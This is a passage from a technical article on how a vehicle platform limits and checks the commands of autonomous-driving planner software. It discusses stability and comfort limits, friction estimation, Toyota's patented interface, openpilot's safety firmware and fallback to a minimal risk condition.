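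Researchers tested the filter with a human driver drifting in figures of eight. The drive-by-wire car imitated a slippery surface with a friction coefficient of 0.3. In one two-second stretch, the filter cut the driving torque by 210 newton-metres and added 1.85 radians of countersteer at the steering wheel, or about 7 degrees at the road wheels. The sideslip stayed below 41 degrees. In a simulation using the driver's original inputs, the car spun.

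This is good evidence that a small amount of arithmetic can keep a car controllable well outside the range of ordinary stability control. However, the comparison is between a real run and a simulation. The researchers also chose the friction of the imitated surface, whereas an ordinary car would have to estimate it.

A recoverable state is only useful if the controller issues the command that recovers it. *Global stability of vehicle-with-driver dynamics via Sum-of-Squares programming* (2025) calculates safe sets for a car at 90 km/h using a model that includes how its human driver corrects the car's motion. Similarly, a platform can't count on a faulty planner to countersteer. If the platform's envelope includes unstable states, the platform needs its own controller that can recover from them.

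### Grip, comfort and a driver's chance to correct

Stability envelopes take their limits from tyre grip. Driver-assistance standards set much lower limits for other purposes. ISO 15622, the standard for adaptive cruise control, limits automatic braking to an average of 3.5 m/s² and acceleration to 2 m/s² at higher speeds. ISO 11270, for lane-keeping assistance, limits sideways acceleration to 3 m/s² and sideways jerk to 5 m/s³. UN Regulation 79, which covers steering equipment, sets the same two limits for automatic lane-keeping in cars.

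Comfort explains part of this. Klomp and colleagues also put the upper end of standard manoeuvring at a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s², and most passengers would find more than that unpleasant. Engineers tune even the thresholds of stability control to avoid "feeling overly restrictive to the driver", in the words of another Stanford dissertation, *Applications of model predictive control to vehicle dynamics for active safety*.

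The envelope's other purpose is to give a driver time to correct an error. A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 0.85 m of space on each side. If the lane-keeping system suddenly steers to one side by mistake, and the platform caps sideways acceleration at 2.94 m/s² and sideways jerk at 2.94 m/s³, the car takes 1.2 seconds to reach the lane marking. Without those caps, a car using all the grip of a dry road gets there in less than half a second. An attentive driver with a hand on the wheel has a reasonable chance of catching the slower error but almost no chance of catching the faster one.

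This justification mostly does not apply to a car with no driver. If nothing corrects the error, the limits only delay the car's departure from its lane by 0.7 seconds. That delay helps if other software detects the error in time, but software can react much faster than a person. If a monitor needs 0.2 seconds, a car steering at full dry grip moves only 16 cm sideways before the correction starts. A driverless car with a fast and reliable monitor could therefore have looser limits than a car with a human supervisor. Without any monitor, the extra time would go unused.

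There are still two reasons to keep the limits fairly low. Passengers in a driverless shuttle may be standing or not wearing seat belts, and a sudden swerve can injure them even without a collision. Drivers in neighbouring lanes can respond to a car that drifts over gradually. But these reasons justify different limits than the driver's reaction time does, and designers who copy 3 m/s² from a lane-keeping standard should be able to say which reason they rely on.

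### The same cap on ice and on dry asphalt

Consider a fixed cap of 2.94 m/s² on sideways acceleration. This is 0.3 g, and caps of about this size appear in Toyota's interface for automated vehicles and in openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. The tyres can only deliver it if

μ ≥ 2.94 / 9.81 = 0.30

On ice with a friction coefficient of 0.1, the tyres can provide at most 0.98 m/s² of acceleration, so the cap permits three times what they can deliver. A planner's request could pass the platform's check and still make the car slide off the road. On dry asphalt with a coefficient of 0.8, the same cap permits only 37% of the available grip.

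Separate caps for braking and cornering are also a problem because both use the same grip. If the platform permits 3.5 m/s² of braking and 2.94 m/s² of cornering at the same time, the combined acceleration can reach 4.57 m/s², which requires a friction coefficient of 0.47. On the slippery wet road from the earlier example, with a coefficient of 0.4, the car could reach either cap but not both at once.

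The obvious remedy is to make the cap depend on the grip, but then the platform has to know the grip.

### Estimating friction

The friction coefficient can be estimated clearly only when the tyres are close to sliding. In gentle driving, tyre force rises with slip at a similar rate on many surfaces. If a car brakes at 2 m/s² without trouble, the coefficient is at least 0.2, which is true of dry asphalt and of many slippery roads.

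In *Road Friction Virtual Sensing*, Acosta, Kanarachos and Blundell call methods that infer grip from the tyres' response "effect-based". Other methods examine the surface itself, for instance by using a camera to detect snow. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) cover both approaches in *A Survey and Comprehensive Taxonomy of Tire-Road Adhesion Coefficient Estimation*, and complain that research on autonomous driving often overlooks how much road surfaces vary.

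Gentle driving gives little information about grip, so some researchers have tried to estimate it from how steeply tyre force rises with slip. Ojala (2026), in *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories*, points out that this measurement is noisy and that the slope doesn't always vary with grip.

Ojala compared several effect-based methods by simulating a front-wheel-drive saloon driving over patches with different friction. The simulated sensors produced noisy readings of position, speed, acceleration, wheel speeds, steering angle and engine torque. The online methods were Kalman filters, which combine a model of the car with each new set of readings. Their adaptive versions ignored the tyres when slip was too small to be informative. Ojala's own method, FrictionMap, processes the whole recording after the drive.

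| Method | Mean error in the friction coefficient | How often the true value lay within the stated range (target 68%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online filters | 0.26 to 0.29 | 8 to 38% |
| Adaptive online filters | 0.10 to 0.14 | 88 to 90% |
| FrictionMap, after the drive | 0.05 | 75% |

The ordinary filters were inaccurate and their uncertainty ranges were far too narrow, which makes them a poor basis for a safety limit. The adaptive filters were much better, and their ranges were somewhat wider than necessary.

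Even the adaptive filters' errors matter, though. Suppose the true friction coefficient is 0.4 and the estimate is 0.54, an error at the upper end of their average errors. The platform calculates that the car can stop from 20 m/s in 38 m, but it needs 51 m. If the estimate is too low by the same amount, the platform restricts the car to about two thirds of its available grip.

These results are probably optimistic for normal traffic. Ojala designed the drive with sharp braking, acceleration and steering so that the tyres would often reach their limit, and expects performance to be worse in natural driving. The road was also perfectly flat. FrictionMap can't help a car during the drive it records, but connected cars could share such maps to warn those behind them of a slippery stretch.

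With a fixed cap, the platform only needs to determine whether the friction coefficient is above 0.30. Telling snow or ice from wet asphalt is easier than measuring friction to two decimal places. A sensible design could keep 2.94 m/s² as the normal cap, lower it when temperature, camera images or wheel slip suggest poor grip, and rely on anti-lock braking and stability control when the platform misjudges the grip.

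### What a tight cap costs in an emergency

On a dry road the cap is never too high, but it may be too low. Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) has to move 2 m sideways, roughly enough to pass a stationary car directly ahead. Without any cap and with a friction coefficient of 0.8, the sideways displacement after a time t is

y = ½ × 7.85 × t²

which reaches 2 m after 0.71 seconds.

With both caps at 2.94, the sideways acceleration needs one second to build up to its maximum. During that second, the car moves aside by

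y = J × t³ / 6 = 0.49 m

and it reaches a sideways speed of 1.47 m/s. From then on it accelerates at a constant 2.94 m/s², and it covers the remaining 1.51 m in 0.63 seconds, so the whole movement takes 1.63 seconds.

| Limits on sideways motion | Time to move 2 m aside | Road used at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 2.94 m/s² and 2.94 m/s³ | 1.63 s | 33 m |
| Jerk cap of 2.94 m/s³ only | 1.60 s | 32 m |
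| 3 m/s² and 5 m/s³, as in ISO 11270 | 1.44 s | 29 m |
| Acceleration cap of 2.94 m/s² only | 1.17 s | 23 m |
| Tyre grip only | 0.71 s | 14 m |

Stopping with full braking takes 25.5 m, so the car can't stop for an obstacle that appears 20 m ahead. Only the car without caps can swerve clear. After 20 m at constant speed, the car with both caps has moved less than half a metre to the side. If it brakes fully in a straight line instead, it hits the obstacle at 33 km/h. If the platform also limits braking to 3.5 m/s², it hits at 58 km/h.

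The jerk cap causes most of the delay. Removing only the jerk cap saves almost half a second, while removing only the acceleration cap saves just 0.03 seconds. A designer who wants to leave more room for emergencies should therefore loosen the jerk cap first.

These calculations treat the car as a point with no width, length or rotation. They assume that the car keeps a constant forward speed while it swerves, that the full sideways acceleration is available at once when there is no cap, and that the perception software and actuators add no delay. They do not cover what happens after the car passes the obstacle.

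More realistic assumptions reduce the advantage of the unrestricted car. If its steering responds after 0.03 seconds and its sideways acceleration takes 0.3 seconds to build up, it needs about 18 m, which leaves only a tenth of a second to detect the obstacle and decide to swerve. When it has moved 2 m aside, it is travelling sideways at about 5.6 m/s and needs about another 2 m to stop moving sideways. It ends up roughly 4 m to the side, which is in the next lane or off the road.

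The restricted car can do a little better than the table shows, because cornering at 2.94 m/s² leaves most of the grip for braking. If it brakes and steers together, it reaches the obstacle at 38 km/h and 1.1 m off-centre. At that offset it would still hit a car but might miss a pedestrian.

The caps' effect on obstacle avoidance also depends on speed, because braking distance grows with the square of speed and swerving distance only in proportion to it. Swerving needs less road than braking above about 40 km/h without caps, but only above about 92 km/h with both caps. So in a slow city vehicle, the caps on sideways motion make almost no difference in this scenario as long as the platform permits full braking. At 72 km/h, they prevent the vehicle from avoiding an obstacle that first appears between about 14 and 25 m ahead, or between 18 and 25 m with the more realistic steering.

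The caps help when a software error makes the planner request a full swerve. After one second, the capped car has moved half a metre sideways and the uncapped car almost four. Whether the caps save lives overall depends on how often the planner requests violent manoeuvres by mistake compared with how often it needs them, and on how bad the outcomes are in each case. Tight caps seem clearly right for a new planner with little testing. The case for them weakens as evidence accumulates that the planner's emergency manoeuvres are usually correct.

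### Hard limits and limits that can give way

Aircraft makers faced a similar choice decades ago. In a dissertation on envelope protection for cars, Efremov (2024) says cars are following the path aircraft took, from control by wire to a defined safety envelope and then to algorithms that protect it.

Airbus sets hard limits. When the flight-control computers are working normally, the pilot cannot bank beyond 67 degrees or pull more than 2.5 g, however far they move the sidestick. On the Boeing 777, the controls become heavier as the aircraft approaches the edge of its envelope, but a pilot who pushes or pulls hard enough can go beyond it.

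Hard limits are most useful in emergencies where the pilot needs the most performance the aircraft can safely deliver. A pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead can pull the stick all the way back, and the computers make the aircraft climb as steeply as it can without stalling. Finding that limit by hand would take time and skill. Anti-lock brakes give car drivers the same benefit.

The strongest argument for overridable limits is that the designers may not have foreseen the situation. In 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 fell into a steep dive over the Pacific. The crew pulled about 5 g while recovering, twice the usual design limit, and landed the badly damaged aircraft with everyone on board alive. A hard limit of 2.5 g might have made the recovery too slow, although computers with hard limits might have prevented the dive.

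Hard limits can also act on false data. In 2008, a faulty unit on a Qantas Airbus A330 sent incorrect values for the angle of the airflow over the wings. In response, the flight-control computers pitched the nose down twice, and more than 100 people were injured. A badly wrong friction estimate could be similarly dangerous in a car, for instance if the platform prevented firm braking on a dry road because it had classified the surface as ice.

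The comparison with aircraft fails because a driverless car has no pilot who can look out of the window and judge the situation independently of the flight-control computers. The override would have to come from the planner, the component that the limits are there to contain. The planner could mark a request as an emergency, but it would also do this when it wrongly detected an obstacle, so the platform couldn't use the mark to tell a real emergency from a false one.

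This suggests treating the two kinds of limit differently. Limits that keep the car controllable should be hard, because exceeding them rarely helps even in a real emergency. The lower limits, which exist for comfort or to slow the effects of errors, could be relaxed when a source independent of the planner confirms the danger, such as a separate radar that detects an object ahead. Without such a source, the makers must choose a fixed value and accept its drawbacks. They can reduce those drawbacks by permitting more braking than swerving, although sudden braking on a motorway is also a serious hazard.

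## What the platform does with a request outside its limits

After choosing the limits, the makers must decide what the platform does with a request that falls outside them. The platform can reduce the request to the limit, but this doesn't work for every command. A request for reverse gear, for example, can't be reduced. Reducing a request also makes the car follow a path that the planner never checked for obstacles.

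### Five responses

In the formulas below, r is the planner's request and u is the value the platform carries out.

*Saturation* replaces a value beyond a limit with the limit itself:

u = min(max(r, u_min), u_max)

A slightly excessive braking request therefore still produces almost all of the braking the planner wanted.

*Rate limiting* bounds how far the command can move in one control step of length Δt:

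u_k = u_(k−1) + min(max(r − u_(k−1), −ρΔt), ρΔt)

Here ρ is the highest permitted rate of change and u_(k−1) is the command from the previous step. A platform that updates 100 times a second and turns the front wheels at no more than 0.4 radians per second can move them by at most 0.004 radians per step, so a request for 5 degrees (0.087 radians) takes 22 steps, or 0.22 seconds. The limit also applies on the way back, so if the planner requested those 5 degrees by mistake and then corrects the request, straightening the wheels takes another 0.22 seconds. Designers can permit faster changes towards zero than away from it, but zero steering is not safe in the middle of a bend.

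*Rejection* leaves the request out altogether:

u = r if the current state permits r, otherwise u = u_(k−1)

A platform that rejects a request can keep the previous command or switch to a predefined one. Rejection suits commands without intermediate values, such as gear changes, but it is a bad rule for brakes. If the limit is 9.8 m/s² and the planner requests 10, a platform that rejects the request adds no braking.

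A platform can also reject requests that don't last long enough. In *Vehicle Platform*, a Toyota patent document, the boot lid moves only after the platform has received the request continuously for one second, so that electrical noise can't open it. If braking requests had the same delay, a vehicle at 72 km/h would travel 20 metres before the platform acted on them.

*Choosing between competing requests*, which engineers call arbitration, is necessary when several sources command the same actuator. For braking, the usual rule is to take the lowest acceleration, counting deceleration as negative:

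a = min(a_1, a_2, …)

Braking whenever either system requests it makes missed braking rarer and false braking more common. If two independent systems each miss 10% of the times the car has to brake, both miss only 1%. But if each brakes without reason once in 10,000 km, the car does so about twice in that distance. Steering has no equivalent rule, because left is not generally safer than right. Averaging the steering requests is worse still, because the car could hit an obstacle that one system would pass on the left and the other on the right.

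The platform can *send its limits to the planner beforehand*, giving u_min and u_max as a capability signal. The planner then chooses a request between them, so the platform doesn't have to change the request, and the planner can check the motion the car will actually make. This doesn't enforce the limits, because it works only if the planner keeps its requests within them.

The table shows the result of each response to the same request. The car is travelling at constant speed when the planner requests an acceleration of 3 m/s². The platform limits acceleration to 2 m/s² and jerk to 2.94 m/s³, and a separate speed controller is requesting 1 m/s².

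| Response | Acceleration command 0.1 s later |
|---|---|
| Saturation alone | 2 m/s² |
| Rate limiting alone | 0.29 m/s² |
| Rejection, keeping the previous command | 0 |
| Choosing the lowest request | 1 m/s² |
| Telling the planner beforehand | at most 2 m/s², if the planner complies |

Real platforms combine these responses, and their order matters when a limit changes suddenly. Say a car is cornering at 2.94 m/s² when the platform detects ice and lowers the permitted sideways acceleration to 0.98 m/s². If the platform saturates the request and then applies a jerk limit of 2.94 m/s³, the command stays above the new limit for 0.67 seconds. If it applies the jerk limit first and then saturates, the command drops at once and breaks the jerk limit. The makers have to decide in advance which limit the platform should break. On ice it should be the jerk limit, because the tyres can't supply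 the higher acceleration.

### Toyota's interface for a detachable planner

Toyota has designed vehicles whose planner is a removable kit, with its own computers and sensors, that another company can develop. *Vehicle And Autonomous Driving System* (Suzuki and Ohashi, 2021), a Toyota patent application, reproduces an early draft of the interface between the kit and the vehicle, from May 2019. *Vehicle Platform* contains version 1.1, from April 2021. These patent documents describe a design, and Toyota may not have put it on the road in this form. The 2019 draft includes a warning to developers that all of its contents may change.

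The kit makes a driving plan, works out the acceleration and front-wheel angle the plan requires, and sends these values to the platform in every communication cycle. The platform therefore receives only the next small step of the plan, not the whole trajectory.

For acceleration, Toyota uses saturation. The platform continuously estimates the strongest acceleration it could produce at full throttle, given the slope and road resistance, and the strongest deceleration it could produce with the brakes. It sends both estimates to the kit. If the kit requests stronger acceleration or deceleration than estimated, the platform reduces the request to the estimate. On a steep hill where the car can accelerate at only 1.2 m/s², a request for 2 m/s² becomes 1.2 m/s².

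This rule limits requests to what the car can physically do, not to a smaller range chosen for safety. The draft lists values down to −9.8 m/s² for the deceleration estimate, which takes the full grip of a good dry road. Under this rule alone, the car would carry out an emergency stop requested by a faulty planner on an empty motorway. The rule does help a healthy planner, which can plan with the acceleration that the car will deliver.

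The platform rejects a request to switch between forward and reverse unless the car is at a standstill, meaning that all four wheel speeds have been zero for a set time. It treats wheel lock the same way, because this command applies the parking brake and puts the transmission in park. These are the easiest limits in the interface to justify, since no emergency requires shifting into reverse at speed.

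Some requests also need a second request alongside them. To hold the car at a stop, the kit first brakes until the speed reads zero and then sends a standstill command. It must keep requesting a gentle deceleration of 0.4 m/s² until the platform reports that the brakes are holding the car. If the kit withdraws either request too early, the platform cancels the change to brake hold. A planner that treats the brakes as on as soon as it sends the standstill command could let the car roll down a slope. After three minutes at a standstill, the platform also applies the parking brake.

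Toyota has several rules for competing requests:

- If the pre-collision system, which brakes for obstacles ahead, acts at the same time as the kit, the platform uses the stronger deceleration.
- If a person in the car presses the brake pedal, the 2019 draft adds the pedal's deceleration to the kit's.
- In autonomous mode, the draft ignores the accelerator pedal.
- If a person turns the steering wheel, the draft uses the larger of two torques, the person's or the kit's. If the person turns it strongly, the platform stops accepting the kit's steering requests.

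These rules can make the vehicle move in a way the kit didn't request, except when the platform ignores the accelerator pedal. Version 1.1 reports to the kit whether the kit's request or the pre-collision system's is controlling the brakes. It also reports when anti-lock braking, traction control or stability control has intervened, which signals to the planner that the tyres have reached their limit.

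The platform sends the kit an "estimated" maximum sideways acceleration, but the value is fixed, even on ice, at 2.94 m/s² (0.30 g) in the draft and 3.432 m/s² (0.35 g) in version 1.1. A planner that treats it as a measurement of the road's grip will take bends much too fast in winter.

### Who enforces the steering limit?

Toyota handles steering differently from acceleration. In the exchange it has patented, the kit requests the limit on how fast the front wheels may turn. The steering system looks up the limit for the car's current speed and sends it back. The kit then calculates an angle that satisfies the limit, and the steering system turns the wheels to that angle. Under the patent's claims, the kit is responsible for staying within the limit, and the patent's flowchart has no step in which the steering system compares the requested angle with the limit before moving the wheels.

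The interface definitions don't specify what the platform does with a request outside the rate limit. In the draft, the requested value "is within" the limit, and in version 1.1 it "should be set within" it. For acceleration, however, both versions specify exactly what the platform does with an excessive value.

Toyota's platform clips excessive acceleration requests, but these documents don't establish that it clips excessive steering requests. It may well do so, because steering controllers commonly have internal limits that their makers don't describe to outside developers, and the steering motor has a top speed in any case. But a planner with faulty software is also the most likely to exceed a limit that it only received in a message. A company that buys such a platform should ask for a test in which the kit deliberately exceeds the steering limit.

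### Checking the steering numbers

In the draft, the front wheels may turn at up to 0.4 radians per second (23 degrees per second) when the car is stationary or moving very slowly. Above 10 km/h, the limit follows from a maximum sideways jerk of 2.94 m/s³.

A formula for this limit follows from the geometry of a turn. For small steering angles δ and wheelbase L (the distance between the axles), the car's sideways acceleration is about

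a_y ≈ v²δ / L

At constant speed v, the sideways jerk is therefore v²/L times the rate at which the wheels turn. To keep the jerk below J, that rate has to stay below

JL / v²

With a wheelbase of 3 m, the formula gives 1.14 radians per second at 10 km/h, almost three times the fixed limit of 0.4. The result falls to 0.4 only at 17 km/h. For the two rules to give the same limit at 10 km/h, the wheelbase would have to be 1.05 m, which is far too short for a car.

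The numbers are consistent if the platform keeps the steering rate at or below 0.4 radians per second until 17 km/h. At 10 km/h, that rate produces a jerk of about 1 m/s³, well within the jerk limit, and Toyota's patented rule only requires the jerk to stay below the chosen value. The rule also lets the relation between speed and steering rate depend on the vehicle's model, weight and tyres. If the steering-rate limit instead followed the formula as soon as the car passed 10 km/h, it would jump upwards, and the numbers would be inconsistent.

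*Vehicle Platform* allows a better check because version 1.1 gives the limit in numbers. It raises the low-speed value to 0.751 radians per second and the permitted jerk to 3.432 m/s³.

| Speed | Toyota's steering-rate limit | Limit from the formula, 3 m wheelbase | Sideways jerk at Toyota's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 km/h | 0.751 rad/s | 0.103 rad/s | 25 m/s³ |
| 40 km/h | 0.469 rad/s | 0.083 rad/s | 19 m/s³ |
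| 67 km/h | 0.287 rad/s | 0.030 rad/s | 33 m/s³ |
| 84 km/h | 0.253 rad/s | 0.019 rad/s | 46 m/s³ |

Toyota's limits are about 6 to 13 times as high as the formula allows. At 84 km/h, the wheelbase would have to be 40 m for the listed rate to produce a jerk of 3.432 m/s³. The formula leaves out understeer, which makes the car respond less to a given steering angle, but including it, with the constant from the earlier stability-control example, raises the permitted rate by less than half at 84 km/h. Tyres also take a moment to build up force, but this delay can't account for a factor of 13 in a sustained turn of the wheels.

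Toyota labels the numbers as front-wheel values, but they may refer to the steering wheel, which turns roughly 15 times as far. The sideways jerk would then be below 3.432 m/s³ at all four speeds. However, a steering-wheel rate of 0.751 radians per second would be very slow for parking, because one and a half turns would take more than 12 seconds.

If the table is correct as labelled, the steering rates it permits can exceed the jerk limit they supposedly come from. At 84 km/h, a planner steering at the permitted rate would exceed the maximum sideways acceleration of 3.432 m/s² in less than a tenth of a second. A platform meant to contain planner faults should therefore calculate sideways acceleration and jerk from its own measurements of speed and steering angle, and limit them directly rather than indirectly through a bound on steering rate.

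### openpilot's separate safety microcontroller

The company comma.ai develops openpilot, an open-source system that people install in ordinary cars. It keeps the car in its lane and at a distance from the vehicle ahead, but the driver has to watch the road at all times. Unlike Toyota's steering interface, openpilot relies on a separate computer to enforce the limits.

*Safety*, a page of comma.ai's openpilot documentation, sets two main requirements. The driver must always be able to take back control immediately by pressing the brake pedal or the cancel button, and openpilot must not change the car's path faster than the driver can safely react. For the second requirement, comma.ai follows the limits in ISO 11270 and ISO 15622, the lane-keeping and cruise-control standards.

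The company says that, under the sideways limits, maximum steering would take 0.9 seconds to move the car 1 m off course. The standards imply roughly the same time. A constant sideways acceleration of 3 m/s² moves the car 1 m in 0.82 seconds, or in 1.10 seconds if the acceleration has to build up at 5 m/s³. The driver therefore has about a second to react, which is probably too little for someone looking at a phone. The company also monitors the driver for distraction.

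The main openpilot software, including the neural network that plans the path, runs on a relatively powerful processor and sends commands to the car's network through a microcontroller called the panda. The panda's firmware is a small C program that has no information about the road. It checks each command before passing it on.

The firmware's most important variable, "controls allowed", becomes true when the driver switches on cruise control and false when the driver brakes or cancels. While it is false, the firmware blocks every steering command that requests torque. The planner can't switch itself on, because the firmware reads the driver's actions directly from the car's network.

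While the value is true, the firmware checks the size of each command and how much it has changed. For a car that accepts steering torque T, the basic conditions are

|T_k| ≤ T_max

|T_k − T_(k−1)| ≤ ΔT_max

The permitted change in torque can differ between increases and decreases. The firmware also limits the total change over a short period, so that a faulty program can't build up a large change by sending small ones too often. The limits vary by car model because the same torque value turns the wheels more in some cars than in others.

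If a command breaks one of these limits, the firmware blocks the message instead of reducing the torque. Rejection makes more sense here than it usually seems to for continuous commands, because the main software already cuts its own commands to the same limits before sending them. A message that still breaks a limit suggests a fault in the main software, so there's little reason to carry out a reduced version of it. Blocking a message is also simpler than rewriting it, which leaves less room for errors in the firmware.

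However, blocking a command leaves the steering motor without a new one. This is acceptable in openpilot because a driver is there to steer. In *Safety*, comma.ai calls this type of system "failsafe passive". In a driverless car, blocking a command in the middle of a bend could send the car off the road, so the platform would need a replacement command.

The design also depends on nobody loosening the limits. Anyone can modify openpilot's open-source code, and many people run their own versions, so comma.ai sets conditions for them. These versions may not weaken driver monitoring or the checks for excessive actuation. If they change the safety code, they can't use the openpilot trademark, and they must keep and pass the complete set of safety tests, plus new tests for whatever they changed. The company bans versions that break the rules, and their users, from its servers. Banned users lose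 some online services, but the ban doesn't stop the modified car from driving.

comma.ai also tests the software in simulation, on the hardware and in cars before each release. The safety tests are a good way to find out whether the firmware blocks what it is supposed to block, because they can send it thousands of forbidden commands. They can't show whether a second is enough time for a real driver to react.

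### Attempts at a common interface

Planner developers who want to use several makers' vehicles would benefit from one standard interface, and so would safety. In Toyota's 2019 draft, the steering sensor may read 0.1 radians when the car is driving straight, and the kit has to add this offset to its requests. A kit that left it out would send the car round a circle of about 30 m radius when it meant to go straight. At 20 km/h the sideways acceleration is only 1 m/s², so no limit on motion would catch the error. (Version 1.1 defines straight ahead as zero.)

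AUTOSAR, a partnership of carmakers and suppliers that standardises software for electronic control units, lets the designer specify what the software does with a value outside a signal's range. The options include replacing the value with the nearest limit, ignoring it, or marking it as invalid. Saturation and rejection are therefore both standard settings, but the designer still has to choose the right one for each signal.

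In Japan, JASPAR's *AD/ADAS Vehicle Control Interface Specification Ver. 1.0* (2020) covers the interface between driving software and the vehicle. Mitsuo Fukuda of Toyota chaired the working group, with deputies from Honda's research company and the supplier Denso. Competing carmakers evidently saw some value in agreeing on this interface.

In the Open SDV Initiative, a newer Japanese project, the planner can request a target speed or a stopping point a certain distance ahead, and the platform works out the acceleration. Under the project's specification, *OSDVI API仕様書 Motion* (2025), the platform reports the lowest and highest targets it can achieve and how often it can accept new ones. It also reports whether its control is normal, paused or abnormal, and gives a reason code if it is abnormal. For steering, it supplies the wheelbase, smallest turning radius, largest steering angle and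 a measure of understeer, which a planner can use to calculate which paths the car can follow.

A planner that requests a speed has less opportunity to demand a violent acceleration, because the platform controls how quickly the speed changes. It also has less control over exactly where the car will be at a given moment, which matters when merging into a gap. Takada (2025), in *Open SDV API Vehicle.Motion*, says the project aims for an interface that works across different vehicles and doesn't need frequent messages, with as little loss of control quality as possible. He acknowledges that nobody has yet shown that it can control a car safely and smoothly, and that many details are undecided.

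### A path that nobody checked

A planner normally checks its trajectory against the lane and the predicted movements of other road users before sending it. If the platform then reduces part of the request, the car follows a trajectory that the planner has not checked.

For example, a car approaches a bend of 50 m radius at 54 km/h (15 m/s) on a dry road. The planner has found the lane clear and requests the steering angle for that radius. The bend requires a sideways acceleration of 15²/50 = 4.5 m/s², which the tyres can supply. But the platform permits only 2.94 m/s², so it reduces the steering angle and leaves the speed unchanged. The car then follows a wider curve, with a radius of 15²/2.94 = 77 m.

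The distance between the two paths after the car has travelled s metres into the bend is approximately

d = ½ s² (1/50 − 1/77)

As in the earlier lane example, the car has 0.85 m to spare on each side. It uses this up after about 16 m, or one second, and then crosses the lane marking on the outside of the bend, where it may meet oncoming traffic or the edge of the road. Without the platform's limit, the car would have stayed in its lane, and the manoeuvre would have been uncomfortable but safe.

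Cutting acceleration can cause similar trouble. If a planner requests 3 m/s² to merge ahead of a truck and receives 2 m/s², the car is 8 m further back than planned after four seconds, and the truck may be in that space.

### Slowing down before cutting the steering

The car could have followed the bend within the limit at a lower speed:

v = √(2.94 × 50) = 12.1 m/s, or 44 km/h

At a comfortable deceleration of 2 m/s², the vehicle has to start slowing about 20 m before the bend. A planner that has been given the limit can do this easily. A platform that receives only the next acceleration and steering angle can't start early enough, because it has no information about the bend until the request to steer arrives. If the interface carries a complete trajectory, the platform can check the path ahead and reduce the speed in time.

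Even without a trajectory, the platform can brake as soon as it begins to limit the steering. As the car slows, the same sideways acceleration produces a tighter turn, so the car gradually returns to a course parallel to the lane. The table shows how far outside the planned path the car gets, assuming it always uses the full 2.94 m/s² of sideways acceleration and the steering responds immediately.

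| Braking from the moment the platform cuts the steering | Largest distance outside the planned path |
|---|---|
| None | crosses the lane marking after 1 s and continues outwards |
| 2 m/s², immediate | 1.7 m |
| 3.5 m/s², immediate | 0.57 m |
| 3.5 m/s², after a delay of 0.15 s | 0.90 m |

Firm, immediate braking keeps the car in its lane, but a delay of 0.15 seconds, like that of the race car's brakes in the tests by Pitschi and colleagues, puts it slightly over the line. Braking at 3.5 m/s² also surprises the driver behind. Firm braking is therefore a useful backup when the planner has failed to slow the car, but slowing before the bend is much better.

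Lowering the speed doesn't fully solve the problem of the unchecked path either, because the car stays on the planned line but reaches each point later than planned. If the plan is to cross 30 m of junction at 54 km/h, the crossing should take 2 seconds. At 44 km/h it takes about 2.5 seconds, and a vehicle from the side may arrive in the extra half second. In most situations this is less dangerous than leaving the lane, and the planner can usually fix it if it receives the new speed quickly enough to plan again.

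### Feedback to the planner

The planner needs to know the limits before it plans and the value that the platform actually carried out. Knowing the applied value matters especially for controllers that accumulate an error over time. Many speed controllers request an acceleration that includes a term I, which grows for as long as the car is too slow:

dI/dt = k × e

where e is the shortfall in speed and k a constant. Say k is 0.1 per second squared and the car climbs a hill for 20 seconds at full power, 2 m/s below its target speed. During this time, I grows by 4 m/s², although the car can't accelerate any harder. When the road levels out and the car reaches its target speed, the controller still requests that extra 4 m/s² and overshoots. Engineers call this wind-up.

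The standard remedy feeds the difference between the applied value u and the request r back into the same term:

dI/dt = k × e + k_b × (u − r)

The constant k_b sets the strength of the correction. When the platform carries out the request in full, u equals r and the correction is zero. When the platform cuts the request, the correction is negative and stops I from growing without limit. Toyota's kit could calculate u because it receives the acceleration limits and the rule for applying them. If a platform cuts steering without reporting it, the planner has to infer the cut from the car's motion, and by then the car may already be well off its path.

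A planner with a software fault may ignore the limits the platform sends it, and a frozen planner won't respond to them at all. The platform therefore has to enforce its limits whether or not it has sent them to the planner. Sending them also gives the platform a simple way to check whether the planner is working. A working planner that receives the limits should exceed them only rarely and briefly, for instance when grip drops suddenly. If its requests stay outside the limits for many control steps in a row, the planner is probably faulty, and the platform should stop trimming the requests and begin a fallback.

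## Reaching a safe state when the planner fails

When the platform stops following the planner's requests, it has to bring the car to rest without them. It still has brakes, steering and measurements of the car's motion, but no view of the road. Braking in a straight line is the simplest response and works well for a slow shuttle, but on a motorway bend it takes the car out of its lane.

### Safe state and minimal risk condition

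ISO 26262 defines a safe state as an operating mode in which a system poses no unreasonable risk after a failure. The system can be one part of a car that is still moving. For example, a power-steering motor that has shut off is in a safe state if a person is holding the wheel.

A *minimal risk condition* describes the whole vehicle. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) quotes the then-current SAE J3016 definition, which did not require the car to stop. The 2021 version of J3016 specifies a stable, stopped condition. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) criticises the term as ambiguous and summarises it as where a vehicle stops and what it does while stopped.

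*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines a *minimal risk manoeuvre* as one that aims to minimise risks in traffic by stopping the vehicle in a safe condition. The manoeuvre leads to a minimal risk condition, defined as a "stable and stopped state of the vehicle that reduces the risk of a crash". Without the words about crash risk, a car stopped on a railway line would meet this definition.

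The right minimal risk condition depends on the place and the fault. BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, gives the example of a car on a motorway with a minor sensor fault, which might pull onto the hard shoulder and brake gently, and a slow urban shuttle with a damaged front lidar, which might stop immediately. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) classifies the manoeuvres used to reach such a condition and sets minimum requirements for the two simplest, a straight stop and a stop within the lane.

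Engineers also distinguish *fail-safe* systems, which stop working harmlessly after a fault, from *fail-operational* systems, which keep working. The emergency button in a shuttle built by the supplier Continental is fail-safe. Its circuit normally carries 8 volts, and the shuttle stops if the voltage falls below 5 or rises above 11, so an electrical fault can also stop the shuttle. A driverless car as a whole can be fail-safe because it may abandon its trip, but its brakes and steering have to be fail-operational until it has stopped.

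### The UN rules in 2026

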